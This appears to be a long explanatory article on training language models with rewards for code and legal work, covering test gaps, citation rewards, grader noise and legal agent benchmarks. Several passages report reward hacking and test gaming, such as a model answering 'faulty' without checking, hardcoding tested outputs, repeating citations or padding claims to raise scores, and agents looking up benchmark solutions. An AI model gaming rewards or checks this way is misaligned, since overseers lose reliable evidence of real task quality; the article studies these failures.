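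This overlap also makes it easy to overestimate what training achieved. If the test problems leak into the training data, the model may score well only because it remembers them. Comparisons can also be unfair if the trained model gets more attempts at each problem than the untrained one. Tu and colleagues found that several widely cited gains shrank substantially or disappeared when they corrected for such flaws. They still consider the method effective, but think that many reports exaggerate how well it works.

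### What makes code easy to check

Some tasks, such as sudoku puzzles, are much easier to verify than to solve. In his 2025 essay *Asymmetry of Verification and Verifier’s Law*, the AI researcher Jason Wei argues that the easier a task is to verify, the easier it is to train AI to do it. He lists five conditions that help: people agree on what a good solution is, checking takes seconds, a computer can check many solutions at once, the check closely tracks real quality, and it can rank solutions instead of only passing or failing them. This "verifier's law" is a rule of thumb, since nobody has measured a precise relationship, but it fits programming well.

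| Property of code | In the deadline example |
|---|---|
| Someone can write correctness as a test | 27 August 2019 must give 27 August 2021 |
| Low cost | No expert has to read the eight attempts |
| Speed | Both tests finish in a fraction of a second |
| Repeatability | The same attempt gets the same result every time |
| Errors point to their cause | The crash message identifies the faulty line |
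| Plentiful public data | Public projects contain many date functions, often with tests and a record of past fixes |

Tests are easy to run but can take a lot of work to write. Before anyone could test the leap-day case, someone had to decide that a deadline should fall on 28 February and not 1 March, which for a real lawsuit is a legal question. Experienced programmers spent more than 40 hours on each task in a benchmark called FrontierCode. Once the tests exist, a developer can run them on millions of attempts.

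Models learn from a great deal of public code in pretraining, before reinforcement learning starts, so they might be better at code than at law even if nobody had used tests in training. Public data also saves work later. To train ARBITER, Deng and colleagues used 20,000 programs written for 6,145 contest problems, and automatic judges had already graded the programs.

### Recent coding results

HumanEval, a set of short programming problems, used to be a standard test. Success rates on it rose from single digits to over 95%, according to the survey *From Code Foundation Models to Agents and Applications* (2025). Researchers have since moved to much harder tasks. Epoch AI's *FrontierSWE (v2)* describes a benchmark with up to 20 hours per task. One task is to rewrite git, the program most programmers use to track changes to their code, in a different programming language.

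In FrontierCS 2, researchers at Berkeley took the code behind 48 published computer science papers and deleted the part that contained each paper's main contribution. An agent then had five hours, without internet access, to write something better than the original. Faisal (2026) reports in *AI Agents Beat Published Researchers' Code in 28 of 48 Tests* that Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 succeeded on 28 of the 48.

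These scores do not show how much reinforcement learning contributed, but Cognition's *Introducing SWE-2* (2026) partly does. Cognition, which sells a coding agent called Devin, further trained an existing model, Kimi K3, with reinforcement learning. The model's scores on four coding benchmarks rose by 4.5 to 5.8 percentage points. Kimi K3 had already had extensive reinforcement learning on code, so the total effect of reinforcement learning is probably much larger.

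### Programs that pass the tests and are still wrong

If the only test of the deadline function used an accident on 27 August 2021, a program that adds 730 days would pass, because the following two years contain no leap day. Training would then reward that program, even though it would miscalculate Mata's deadline.

Real tests have such gaps too. Deng and colleagues tested ARBITER on 1,046 contest programs that had passed the standard tests before another user found an input that broke them. ARBITER found a working counterexample for 51% of these programs, compared with 31% for the same model before training. Although a counterexample proves that a program is wrong, a program may still have errors if none is found.

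Tests can also be too strict. *Introducing FrontierCode* (Lu, Pan and colleagues, 2026) describes tests that reject a correct solution because it uses a different function name or words an error message differently. Training on such tests would teach the model to avoid correct programs.

Models can also learn to satisfy the tests without doing the task. An extreme solution to the deadline problem would return the expected dates for the two tested accidents and nothing useful for any others. Hidden tests with other dates would catch this, but some shortcuts are less obvious. Deng and colleagues first tried rewarding their model only for judging correctly whether a program was faulty. Since 85% of the training programs were faulty, the model could do well by usually answering "faulty" without checking. Its average tool use fell from 4.9 times per program to less than one. Its reward kept rising,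 but its accuracy on a separate set of programs stayed between 56% and 58%.

They fixed this by changing the reward. A correct "faulty" verdict now earned only 0.05 out of 1, while an input that broke the program earned 0.75. The model got smaller rewards for intermediate steps, such as producing an input that the problem's rules allowed. This worked because a computer could check the evidence as well as the verdict. However, the model could still guess that a program was correct, since no single input can prove a program correct.

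Agents can also take shortcuts during evaluation. Epoch AI's *FrontierCode 1.1* explains that the benchmark gives a zero to any run flagged for looking up the solution online.

Tests are especially likely to miss security flaws, because these often appear only when an attacker sends an input that the programmer never thought to test. Cognition's *FrontierCode 2.0* (2026) describes an agent that found a vulnerability while a new version of the benchmark was being prepared. A real project had already accepted the vulnerable code, and the project's own checks had not caught the flaw.

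### Would a maintainer accept the change?

Maintainers are the programmers who look after a shared software project. They review proposed changes, known as pull requests, and "merge" the good ones into the project. They may not want a change even if it passes every test, perhaps because it is hard to read or will cause trouble later.

METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, asked four maintainers from three projects to review 296 code changes written by five models from 2024 and 2025. Most of the changes had passed the automatic tests of SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark built from real problems in public projects. According to *Many SWE-bench Passing PRs Would Not Be Merged into Main* (2026), the maintainers would have rejected about half of the changes that passed. Some of the rejected changes had poor style or did not follow the project's conventions, but others broke other code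 or did not solve the original problem.

The maintainers did not know who had written each change. When METR showed them human-written changes that the projects had merged, they accepted only 68%. Expert reviewers are less consistent than a test, and the estimate of "about half" accounts for this. METR also warns that the models had no chance to respond to reviewers' comments, as a human programmer normally would, and that newer models might do better.

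FrontierCode tries to include this kind of judgement in the benchmark. Maintainers wrote the tasks and listed what a change must do before they would merge it. A change that fails any of these requirements scores zero. Otherwise, it earns points for qualities such as readability. Some of the checks are ordinary tests, while others limit which files the agent may change. One check runs the agent's own new tests on the old, broken code. These tests should fail, since a test that passes on broken code has not detected the problem.

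One task requires a function called LOG_WARNING that prints every warning in a program. Claude Opus 4.8 used it for the first line of a long warning and printed the remaining lines directly. Lu and colleagues count this as a failure even though the output is identical. If someone later changed LOG_WARNING to send warnings to a file, only the first line would go there, and no test of the program's current behaviour would catch this.

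A language model grades some of these requirements, and Lu and colleagues acknowledge that this kind of grading is subjective. To make it more reliable, they ask each task's author to try to cheat the grading, and then to write a valid solution that differs from the original. The author also writes four solutions of different quality to check whether the scores distinguish them. Cognition has a commercial interest in arguing that passing tests is not enough, but METR's results also suggest this.

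Models have improved quickly on this benchmark too. In June 2026, Opus 4.8 scored 13.4% on its 50 hardest tasks, the best result at the time. Claude Fable 5 later scored about 30% on the hardest subset, according to Anthropic's *Working at the frontier*, and Cognition's staff at first suspected a bug. In October, Cognition released version 2.0 of the benchmark, with larger tasks and more requirements.

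| Model | Version 1.1 | Version 2.0 | Drop in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 54.6% | 45.5% | 9.1 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 53.3% | 42.8% | 10.5 |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 47.5% | 26.3% | 21.2 |
| Kimi K3 | 44.2% | 17.7% | 26.5 |

The gap between Opus 5.5 and Kimi K3 grew from about 10 points to 28. Version 2.0 puts more weight on things an agent should work out for itself. For example, if the task describes a bug in one place and similar code has the same bug, the agent should fix both. Weaker models may be much worse at noticing work they weren't told to do. But the tasks also became larger and came from more projects, so the table can't show how much of the gap is due to that difference.

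### Answering instead of declining

Software tests reward guessing in the same way as the question-and-answer tests that Kalai and colleagues criticised. This does little harm in programming, where running the code often exposes a bad guess, but a model trained this way could also guess on questions where no such check exists.

Tu and colleagues looked for this effect in factual questions. DeepSeek-V3 left 480 questions unanswered, while R1, which DeepSeek trained with reinforcement learning, left 81. R1 was also more accurate on the questions both models answered (34.6% compared with 27.5%), but its accuracy was only modest on the ones V3 had left unanswered.

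Training on worked examples, like reinforcement learning, can make a model decline to answer less often. A version of the smaller model Qwen2.5-32B trained this way left 76 questions unanswered, down from 2,492, with almost no change in accuracy on the questions that both versions attempted. Tu and colleagues recommend that developers track how often a model declines as well as how often it is right, and design rewards that also favour declining when the evidence is weak and supporting answers with sources.

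## What can replace a test when training on law

In reinforcement learning, a developer can reward a program that calculates a passenger's last day to sue because someone has already decided which dates are right. A legal brief has no such answer key, so the developer has to score something else, and every option so far measures only part of what makes legal work accurate.

### Why law is hard to test

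A legal brief can't be run like code to check whether it works, and a court can take months to rule on one. Training needs a huge number of scores, and each has to reflect the quality of the attempt. A ruling reflects not only the quality of the brief but also the facts, the other side's lawyers and the judge. For example, when a creditor's lawyer made citation errors before the Seventh Circuit, the judges disagreed about whether the conduct deserved a sanction.

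The right answer also changes with place and time. *Closing the Loop* (Heydari and Leowald, 2026) mentions a lawsuit over whether a dredge counted as a "vessel". The appeals court treated the question as settled by an earlier decision that a similar construction platform was not a vessel. The Supreme Court reversed in 2005. After that, a training question that still had "not a vessel" as its correct answer would have rewarded a mistake.

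Some legal questions have more than one defensible answer. The legal philosopher H.L.A. Hart gave the example of a rule that bans vehicles from a park. It clearly covers cars, but a judge must use discretion to decide whether it covers bicycles, toy cars or a tank on a war memorial. Philosophers call this vagueness "open texture". Oliver Wendell Holmes, later a Supreme Court judge, argued that judges' political views, and even their prejudices, had shaped the law more than logic had. Lawyers are paid to argue both sides of a dispute, so a reward given for only one conclusion would penalize good work for the other side.

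Finally, many of the sources cost money. Chen, Parker and colleagues (2026) point out in *Thomson* that authoritative evidence is often in licensed databases, not on the open web. They work for Thomson Reuters, which owns Westlaw, so this is less of a problem for them than for most developers.

### The case that much of the law is settled

Heydari and Leowald think a large part of legal work has right answers, such as when a deadline falls, how much tax is due and who qualifies for a benefit. They cite figures from an insurer of Oregon lawyers, in which missed deadlines account for 28% of malpractice claims and 34% of damages. These figures overstate what better calculation could prevent, because lawyers also miss deadlines by forgetting them.

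They also argue that court decisions keep settling open questions. The philosopher John Horty describes a precedent as a ranking of reasons. Suppose a court bans mopeds from the park because they are fast and dangerous, even though people ride them for fun. A later court then has to ban a motor scooter that poses the same danger and allow a child's tricycle, which there is no reason to ban. Whether to ban an ambulance remains an open question until a court weighs emergencies against danger.

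This describes well what lower courts do most of the time, but the dredge case shows that a higher court can reopen a question that looked settled. Still, the argument weakens the claim that law can't be checked. Anyone can look up whether a case exists, and anyone who has the text can check whether a quotation is accurate. A typical brief contains dozens of such questions and a few that are contested. A developer can score the checkable questions automatically, as long as the model doesn't learn to do well on them at the expense of the contested ones.

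### Citation lookup

Chen, Parker and colleagues trained Thomson, a pair of models built on the openly available Qwen models. One of their rewards is the share of cited authorities that exist in a database. If a draft cites ten cases and only *Varghese* is fake, it scores 0.9 on this reward.

A model could game this reward by citing the same famous case again and again. To discourage that, a second reward measures diversity:

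*D* = number of different authorities / sum of √*n* over those authorities

Here *n* is the number of times the draft cites each authority. A draft that cites *Fishman* nine times and nothing else gets the full existence reward, but its diversity score is 1/√9, or 0.33. Citing a case twice is often reasonable, and it lowers the score only to 0.71. A third reward checks whether a citation's text and its link lead to the same document, which should catch some mismatched names. A fourth checks the format.

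A draft that cited ten real but irrelevant cases in the correct format would still get full marks on all four. Chen, Parker and colleagues therefore added a reward that uses a model grader. The grader splits the draft into separate claims and compares each with the documents cited in the same paragraph.

| The cited source | Score for the claim |
|---|---|
| Fully supports the claim | 1 |
| Partly supports it | 0.5 |
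| Is missing | 0.1 |
| Is irrelevant | 0.05 |
| Contradicts it | 0 |

The draft's score is the average of its claims' scores. A claim with an irrelevant citation scores lower than one with no citation, so the model gains nothing by adding irrelevant citations to unsupported claims. A claim without its own support also gets full marks if it follows from claims the grader has already verified.

In the first stage of reinforcement learning for the smaller Thomson model, the share of claims that their sources fully supported rose from 47% to 65%. Claims without a citation fell from 13% to about 1%. Chen, Parker and colleagues attribute this drop to an easy trick of attaching citations to paragraphs that had none. Irrelevant citations fell more slowly, from 19% to 14%. The share of claims contradicted by their sources rose to 9% partway through and ended about where it began. The rise in support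 is encouraging, but the figures come from the same kind of grading that supplied the reward, so an independent check would be more convincing.

An average can also reward padding. A draft with five supported claims and five contradicted ones scores 0.5. If the model adds ten trivial claims copied from its sources, the score rises to 0.75 without fixing any of the five errors. Thomson's other rewards, which penalise irrelevant claims and unnecessary sentences, partly prevent this.

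The lookup also depends on which cases the database covers. Liu and colleagues searched CourtListener for the citations in old appeal briefs and could not find about a tenth of them. A developer who relied on CourtListener alone would penalise many real citations, and the model might learn to avoid cases that only Westlaw or Lexis covers.

### Exam answers

Exams come with answer keys, which makes them the closest thing law has to a ready-made set of software tests. Cai, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Unilaw-R1*, used multiple-choice questions from Chinese legal exams to train a small model with 7 billion internal numbers. They first had DeepSeek-R1 answer the questions and kept mainly the explanations that led to the right answer. Their model learned to imitate these. It then went through reinforcement learning on 8,000 questions with this reward:

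*R* = 0.9 × answer + 0.1 × format + 0.1 × legal validity

The answer score is 1 if the model's choice matches the key and 0 otherwise. The format score is 1 if the reasoning and the answer are in the right places. A model grader gives the reasoning 0, 1 or 2 points for legal validity.

The maximum score is 1.2. A model gets 1.0 for picking the right option even if its reason is legally worthless, and 0.3 for sound reasoning that leads to the wrong option. Training therefore mostly rewards picking the right option, and a lucky guess scores as much as knowing the answer.

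Unilaw-R1 performed about as well as a distilled version of DeepSeek-R1 more than four times its size. Cai and colleagues report that it also beat a standard model of its own size by an average of 6.6% on two broader sets of legal tests, so training on exams can improve a small model's legal knowledge or test-taking. The gain comes from both imitation and reinforcement learning, so we can't tell from it how much the reward contributed.

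Answer keys also go out of date. Some of the questions came from exams held between 2015 and 2021, and on 1 January 2021 China's new Civil Code replaced its separate laws on contracts, marriage and other subjects. Training on an old key could reward an answer based on a repealed law. Exam takers also don't have to find a case, quote it accurately or notice that a client has asked the wrong question.

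### The probability of a reference answer

An answer key works for multiple-choice questions, but a correct written answer can be worded in many ways. RLPR, short for reinforcement learning with reference probability reward, doesn't require an exact match. The model writes its reasoning, and the training software measures how likely the model would be to write a reference answer next. The model earns a reward if its reasoning makes the reference answer more likely.

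For example, a model might be asked how long an injured passenger has to sue under the Montreal Convention, where the reference answer is "two years". If it assigns that answer an average probability of 0.4 without reasoning and 0.9 after reasoning, the reward is the difference, 0.5.

The method averages the probabilities of the answer's fragments instead of multiplying them, so one unexpected word lowers the score much less. Suppose a reference answer has five fragments, and the model gives four of them a probability of 0.9 each and the fifth, an unusual synonym, 0.01. The product is less than 0.007, but the average is 0.72.

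Tianyu Yu and colleagues introduced RLPR in 2025 and reported gains on general-knowledge and maths questions, which usually have short answers. A legal memo is much longer, and two good memos may have few sentences in common. The method also needs someone to write the reference answers, and if one were wrong or out of date, the model would learn the error.

RLPR's reward doesn't depend on whether the reasoning is true. If the reference answer is that bankruptcy does not extend the deadline, a model can raise that answer's probability by citing *Ireland*, the real decision on this point, or by inventing a case with the same holding. Both could get the same reward, so RLPR would also need a citation check.

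### Case outcomes

Court records contain a huge number of decisions, so a developer could hide the result of each case and reward the model for predicting it. Once a case is over, the result is public and checking the prediction against it costs nothing. Such forecasts could help a lawyer decide whether to settle.

The outcome of a case is a poor reward for accuracy, though. The High Court in London dismissed the challenge to the boy's prosecution even though the prosecutor's record cited a case that did not exist. Renfer's legal position was valid despite his false quotations. Rewarding the winning side's documents would teach the model to repeat both sets of errors. It would also give no reward to a good brief for a client with weak facts.

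A model can also predict case outcomes well by exploiting patterns that have little to do with the law. Appeals courts uphold most of the decisions they review, so a model that always predicts they will uphold the decision is often right. Learning which judges favour which side could also improve its predictions without teaching it to state a holding correctly. None of the rewards in Thomson's published list depends on who won a case.

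One of them uses courts' later decisions as an answer key. The model has to match paragraphs that overrule part of an earlier decision with the paragraphs they overrule, and its score falls if it misses a pair or adds a false one. The task is narrow, but it trains the model to recognise when a case is no longer good law.

### Rubrics and model graders

For drafting, advice and other open-ended work, Chen, Parker and colleagues had legal experts write questions and refine rubrics, which are lists of grading criteria. A model grader scores each attempt from 1 to 7 on four to six criteria. The training software combines the scores with a geometric mean, which a single low score pulls down more than it would an ordinary average. For example, scores of 7, 7, 7 and 1 have an ordinary average of 5.5 but a geometric mean of 4.3. An attempt that isn't the kind of document requested gets zero.

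These rubrics grade only the quality of the reasoning, because a grader without access to the sources can't reliably judge whether the law is right. A well-organised argument built on the fabricated *Varghese* case could score well, so the citation rewards have to catch the error.

The smaller Thomson model learned some criteria much faster than others. Its score for general legal questions rose from about 0.87 to 0.94, and its score for clear writing in research reports rose from 0.91 to 0.95. The score for completeness barely moved, which is worrying because omissions are hard to catch. The model improved at drafting at first, then lost part of the gain.

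Model graders also need more compute than software tests. Reinforcement learning for the larger model used 32 Nvidia B200 chips solely for grading, for about 200 hours in total.

### What a grader's mistakes do to learning

Suppose a model grader passes or fails each attempt and is wrong about one time in eight. A group of eight attempts then contains one wrong reward on average, and about two thirds of groups contain at least one.

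If two of the eight attempts are good, an accurate grader gives those two an advantage of +1.73 and the others −0.58. If the grader wrongly passes one bad attempt, all three passing attempts get +1.29, and training reinforces the bad attempt as strongly as the good ones. If it wrongly fails one of the good attempts, that attempt gets −0.38, and training makes correct work less likely.

The damage is worst on hard questions, where most attempts are bad and the grader has more chances to pass one by mistake.

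| Good attempts out of 8 | Average number that pass | Share of passes that are wrong |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 100% |
| 1 | 1.75 | 50% |
| 2 | 2.5 | 30% |
| 4 | 4 | 12.5% |
| 7 | 6.25 | 2% |

When all eight attempts are bad, the model learns nothing from a reliable test. The unreliable grader passes at least one of them about two thirds of the time. If it passes exactly one, that attempt gets an advantage of +2.65, the largest possible in a group of eight.

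Random grading mistakes partly cancel out over many groups. A good attempt passes seven times in eight and a bad one only once in eight, so their average scores differ by 0.75 instead of 1. The model still improves, but more slowly and less steadily. The developer could also grade each attempt three times and use the majority result. If the mistakes were independent, this would cut the error rate from 12.5% to about 4.3%, but it would take three times as much grading.

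Chen, Parker and colleagues screen their graders for this kind of noise. They have a grader score the same attempts several times, then calculate the ratio of how much scores differ between attempts to how much they vary for the same attempt. A ratio near 1 means the real differences are about as large as the noise. The grader in this example has a ratio of about 1 when two of the eight attempts are good. The researchers found that the ratio helped predict whether a reward would rise during training.

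A consistent grading mistake is more dangerous than a random one. Suppose a grader's only mistake is to pass every attempt that cites a real case for a point the case does not support. Grading each attempt several times and taking the majority vote won't catch this. Training makes such attempts more common, so a grader that was wrong one time in eight at the start is soon wrong much more often, even though it has not changed. The reward keeps rising while the work gets worse. Developers can detect this only by having someone check a sample against the sources.

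### Expert preferences

An expert can compare two answers and choose the better one, instead of scoring a single answer against a rubric. Experts are too slow and expensive to judge every attempt in training, so developers typically use the experts' choices to train or adjust an automatic grader. Chen, Parker and colleagues checked their graders against experts' preferences.

Thomson was also trained on pairs of answers, one marked as better. In one pair, the task was to summarise an English practice note on McKenzie friends, people who help someone in court without being their lawyer, for a research question about Scotland. The worse summary said that the note referred to *McKenzie v McKenzie* and cited the case as [1970] 3 All ER 362. The note does not list the case, and the page number should be 1034. The better summary kept to the note and warned that the note was not Scottish authority.

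Here the better answer had the higher factuality score, 0.94 to 0.71. Experts comparing the two summaries without opening the note might have chosen the other, because it names the leading case and looks better researched. A model trained on such choices could learn to add impressive citations.

In a blind comparison of more than 3,000 conversations, experts preferred Thomson to each of five systems from OpenAI and Anthropic, most clearly on legal questions. But Thomson could search licensed legal databases, while the other systems could search only the web, so the result is better evidence for the value of access to sources than for the value of the rewards used in training.

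### Translating statutes into formal logic

Heydari and Leowald propose the reward that comes closest to a software test. A language model would translate a statute into a program, and a separate checker would look for faults in the program. The programs would be written in an extension of Catala, a programming language designed for law, in which each general rule has a list of exceptions. If one exception applies, the program uses it, and if two apply, it reports a conflict.

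German deadlines are one example. A period that starts with an event normally begins the next day. If the last month has no corresponding day, the period ends on the last day of that month, and a deadline that falls on a weekend or holiday moves to the next working day. Given these rules, a checker can search for any date that would break a stated condition, such as the requirement that a deadline never fall before the event. If it proves that no such date exists, the condition holds for every possible date, which ordinary tests can't show.

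A program's tests would come from legal commentaries and worked examples. A well-formed program would get full marks if it passed all of them and part marks if it failed some. Any other program would get no marks.

Heydari and Leowald only propose this system. They have no results for it and state that they have not compared it with other legal AI. They cite some encouraging evidence from other researchers. GPT-4.1 translated French tax law into Catala with valid syntax 88.8% of the time, though a program with valid syntax can still contain the wrong rule. Catala has also exposed a fault in the software that calculates French family benefits.

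Heydari and Leowald call the reward "non-gameable", which is too strong. Two of the conditions in their German example are that the final deadline can't come before the event or before the unadjusted deadline. A program that added a month too many would meet both conditions, and only a worked example with the right date would catch the error. The reward therefore depends on the quality of its tests, as in ordinary programming. Heydari and Leowald acknowledge that a program may encode the wrong rule, which they call the "specification gap".

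The gap is wider for contested law. Another of their examples is the US Constitution's Commerce Clause, which lets Congress regulate trade between states. Their program would make the model address five factors in order, but the model would judge each one itself, so it could give five bad answers and still pass. The program also treats the other factors as irrelevant if the regulated activity is not economic. A checker would enforce that rule perfectly, even though the Supreme Court declined to adopt a categorical rule of that kind in *United States v. Morrison*, a 2000 case that they cite.

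The approach looks most promising for calculations that many people need, such as tax and benefits, where the number of users justifies having experts write the rules carefully once. It would have been less useful to Schwartz. A program could have added two years to the date of the flight, but someone would first have had to decide whether bankruptcy paused the deadline.

### What Thomson Reuters and OpenAI disclose

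Thomson Reuters has published an unusual amount about how it trained its model. The final run for the larger version cost less than $450,000, out of about $40 million for the whole project. That version averaged 78.4 on legal tests, up from 73.3 for the original Qwen model and about level with Claude Opus 4.8 at 78.3. Its coding average fell from 43.9 to 39.9. Thomson Reuters also used further pretraining and training on preference pairs, so the legal gain didn't come from the rewards alone. Some of the citation scoring applied only to the smaller model. An average over many legal tests also doesn't measure how often the model still invents a case.

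OpenAI says much less about Astra for Law, which it launched on 17 September 2026. OpenAI's *Introducing Astra for Law* (2026) describes it as GPT-6 Astra combined with "settings, tools, and context" for legal work. Riley (2026), in *OpenAI launches Astra for Law, a GPT-6 configuration for legal research*, explains that it is not a new model. OpenAI added instructions for legal analysis and a search index of American statutes, regulations, court rules and cases, with the case law taken from CourtListener. OpenAI had previously custom-trained a model on case law with the legal AI company Harvey, according to OpenAI's *Harvey*.

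There are only hints about how the underlying model learned law. Artificial Lawyer's *Harvey + Legora on OpenAI’s GPT-6 Astra* (2026) quotes OpenAI as saying that GPT-6 Astra had "targeted training for professional environments". That training could include any or none of the rewards above. OpenAI's *Public Summary of Training Content for GPT-6 Astra* (2026) adds that the model is not a modified version of an earlier one.

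Astra for Law correctly answered 54% of 200 legal research questions from the testing company Vals AI, according to Riley. GPT-6 Astra with ordinary web search answered 38.7% correctly. Both used the same underlying model with the same training, so the 15-point difference came from the legal index and the instructions, not from a new reward.

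## Grading legal work with rubrics and expert judgement

Legal memos have no answer key, so anyone testing a model on them has to decide who writes the grading criteria, who applies them, and whether a nearly correct memo earns any credit. These choices affect scores. In late 2026, two companies tested Meta's model Muse Wonder on legal tasks from the same private collection, and it scored 24% with one and 10% with the other.

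### Bar exams and LegalBench

Early tests mostly used questions with fixed answers, because a computer can score them. The most famous was the bar exam, which most American law graduates must pass before practising. Developers announced that their models could pass it. Stanford HAI, in *Hallucinating Law*, contrasted these announcements with Dahl and colleagues' finding that models gave false answers to specific legal questions 69% to 88% of the time.

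Both results can be true. A candidate can pass the bar with many wrong answers, and a multiple-choice question only requires the candidate to recognise the right answer among the options. Schwartz needed a real case on bankruptcy and time limits, and he had no list of options to choose from.

LegalBench, which lawyers and AI researchers built together in 2023, covers many more kinds of legal reasoning. According to its website, *A collaboratively built large language model benchmark for legal reasoning*, the benchmark should help lawyers see which types of task models do well and which they do badly. Most of its tasks still have fixed answers. According to LegalBench's *Task organization*, a program can score all but a few tasks, which require free-form writing.

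Answering such short questions well is a different skill from finishing a long assignment. Harvey, the legal AI company, further trained Kimi K3 for legal agent work. Harvey's *Post-Training Update* reports that the new model did much better than the original on two agent tests it had not seen in training, while its results on LegalBench and similar knowledge tests held steady.

### Harvey's Legal Agent Benchmark

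On 6 May 2026 Harvey released the Legal Agent Benchmark, or LAB. *Open-Sourcing Harvey’s Long Horizon Legal Agent Benchmark* (Grupen, Pereyra and Pereyra, 2026) describes 1,250 tasks from 24 practice areas, with more than 75,000 grading criteria, or about 60 per task. The tasks imitate a law firm partner delegating work to a junior lawyer. An agent gets a short instruction, typically about 50 words, and a folder of documents, and has to produce something the partner could review, such as a memo.

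One task concerns the fictional purchase of Crestview Software Solutions for $458 million. Many business contracts have a change-of-control clause, which gives the other party rights if someone buys the company, such as the right to cancel the contract or demand repayment of a loan. The agent has to find these clauses in Crestview's contracts and write a report for the team handling the deal. *Analyze Change of Control Provisions Across Target's Material Contracts*, the task's entry in an online viewer, lists 19 files, including credit agreements, a lease and an employment contract. The agent has to work out which files, if any, are irrelevant.

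The task's files contain nine planted legal problems, and the report is graded on 57 pass-or-fail criteria. Each problem has four to nine criteria, covering the facts, how serious the problem is, how much money is at stake and what to do about it. An easy criterion requires the report to identify that Crestview's Pinnacle licence stops being exclusive after a sale. A harder one requires it to reconcile agreements that define "change of control" differently.

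A report completes the task only if it meets all 57 criteria, and a model's all-pass rate is the share of tasks it completes. The first rates appeared on 26 May in *Initial Results on Legal Agent Benchmark* (Grupen, Pereyra and Pereyra, 2026). Claude Opus 4.7 had the highest, at 7.1%, and two other Claude models scored 5.4% and 4.2%. GPT-5.5 completed 2.1% of the tasks, and Gemini 3.5 Flash less than 1%. Opus took about 22 minutes and $50.90 per task, which is a low price for a finished memo but less attractive if a lawyer still has to correct it.

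In the logs, agents that checked their draft and then changed it had all-pass rates 1.5 points higher on average, while those that skipped review scored 1.2 points lower. These differences are large given that the best model scores 7.1%. But they are correlations, and agents may revise more on tasks they can already do well.

LawSites' *Some Thoughts on Harvey's Launch of LAB* (2026) calls LAB the most ambitious public attempt so far to measure what legal agents can do, but points out that Harvey sells legal AI and that its own team chose what counts as good work. Outside testers have since run the benchmark, which reduces the conflict of interest in running the test but not in choosing the criteria.

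### No credit for work with a hallucination

A rubric lists what a document should contain, but it can't list every false statement a model might add. A report could therefore meet all 57 criteria in the Crestview task and still refer to a contract that doesn't exist.

Artificial Analysis published its first version of the benchmark in July 2026, using 120 private tasks from Harvey. *Announcing Harvey LAB-AA* (2026) reports that Claude Fable 5 led with 14.2% and that 13 of the 28 models completed no tasks. That version had no separate check for hallucinations, and Gemini 3.1 Pro did all the grading.

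Artificial Analysis' *Harvey LAB-AA v1.1 Benchmark* describes the current version, which adds such a check. Harvey's studies had found that hallucinations strongly affect which documents lawyers prefer. The check compares each document with the files the agent received. A false statement counts as material if it would mislead a reader on a point of substance, and a single material hallucination reduces the task's score to zero. Three models from different companies now grade the work, and a task's score is the share of them that find every criterion met.

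As of 3 December 2026, Astra for Law 6.2, an update of OpenAI's legal configuration, led with a score of 20.8%. OpenAI had announced this first-place result in *Astra for Law leads in legal intelligence* (2026). Astra for Law's legal search index may give it an advantage.

Vals AI runs another version, also with 120 private tasks from Harvey. Its method, described in *HLAB-Vals-1.1* (2026), uses two model graders and has no separate hallucination check. The table compares the two companies' scores for some leading models. The criteria and hallucination figures are from Artificial Analysis, for each model's highest setting.

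| Model | Criteria met | Material hallucinations per task | Artificial Analysis score | Vals AI score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Astra for Law 6.2 | 94.4% | 0.03 | 20.8% | Not listed |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 93.8% | 0.06 | 15.0% | 16.3% |
| Muse Wonder Full | 95.5% | 0.62 | 13.1% | 23.3% |
| Muse Wonder | 95.1% | 0.89 | 10.0% | 23.8% |
| Grok 4.7 | 92.8% | 0.74 | 9.4% | 18.3% |
| Qwen4 Max | 91.2% | 0.36 | 9.4% | 21.3% |
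| Muse Spark 1.3 | 96.0% | 1.68 | 8.9% | Not listed |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 91.0% | 0.75 | 7.2% | 5.0% |

Muse Spark 1.3 meets more criteria than any other model in the table but produces more than 50 times as many material hallucinations as Astra for Law. A law firm that chose a model by the criteria alone would pick Muse Spark 1.3, the model most likely to give it false information.

The hallucination check probably explains much of the gap between the two companies' scores. If a model averages *h* material hallucinations per task, spread randomly across tasks, the share of tasks without any is e^−*h*. For Muse Wonder Full that is e^−0.62, or 54%. Multiplying its Vals AI score of 23.3% by 54% gives 12.6%, close to the 13.1% that Artificial Analysis found. The same estimate works well for Muse Wonder, Grok 4.7 and GPT-6.2 Astra. It fails for Qwen4 Max, where it predicts about 15%, and for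 Claude Fable 5.2, which scored higher under the stricter rule. The companies also use different graders and give the agents different tools, so hallucinations can't explain the whole gap.

Gemini 4 Argon led Vals AI's own ranking on 19 November, passing 27.1% of tasks and meeting 96.3% of criteria. It isn't among the top 15 at Artificial Analysis.

Small differences in these rankings mean little. With 120 tasks, a score of 20.8% has a 95% range of roughly 14% to 28%, and Astra for Law is ahead of GPT-6.2 Astra by the equivalent of seven tasks. Artificial Analysis also gives results for each area of practice, but five tasks per area are too few to be reliable. The hallucination check compares a document with the files supplied, so a low hallucination figure shows that a model rarely invents facts about the client's papers, but is much weaker evidence that it rarely invents case law.

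### Why 94% of criteria can mean 21% of tasks

Astra for Law meets 94.4% of criteria and completes about 21% of tasks. On a task with 62 criteria, close to the average in LAB, a model with a 94.4% chance of meeting each one would miss three or four on average. If the criteria were independent, it would meet all of them about 3% of the time (0.944^62). Astra's actual completion rate is seven times as high, even though it also fails some tasks because of hallucinations.

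The main reason is that the criteria aren't independent. An agent that never opens the Pinnacle licence will fail every criterion about it, and one that reads it carefully will probably meet most of them. In the extreme case, a report would meet either all of a problem's criteria or none of them. The Crestview task would then amount to nine pass-or-fail problems instead of 57 separate criteria, and the chance of passing would be 0.944^9, or about 60%. The real figure should lie between 3% and 60%.

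Tasks also differ in difficulty. If a model met 98.6% of the criteria on the easier half of its tasks and 90.2% on the harder half, its average would still be 94.4%. But it would complete about 42% of the easier tasks and almost none of the harder ones, for an overall rate of 21%.

Rubric length has a similar effect. *Identify Tech License Term Sheet Issues*, one of the public tasks, has 41 criteria, and *Extract License Grant Terms from Executed Agreements* has 133. A model that meets each criterion 94.4% of the time would complete the shorter task 9% of the time and the longer one about once in 2,000 attempts. Short rubrics therefore raise the average. Differences in length also make it unwise to compare areas of law, since a low score may only reflect longer rubrics.

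The same arithmetic explains why scores can rise quickly once models are good. If each task has 62 independent criteria, a model that meets 98.9% of them completes half its tasks, and it needs to meet 99.8% to complete 90%.

### Is all-pass a fair standard?

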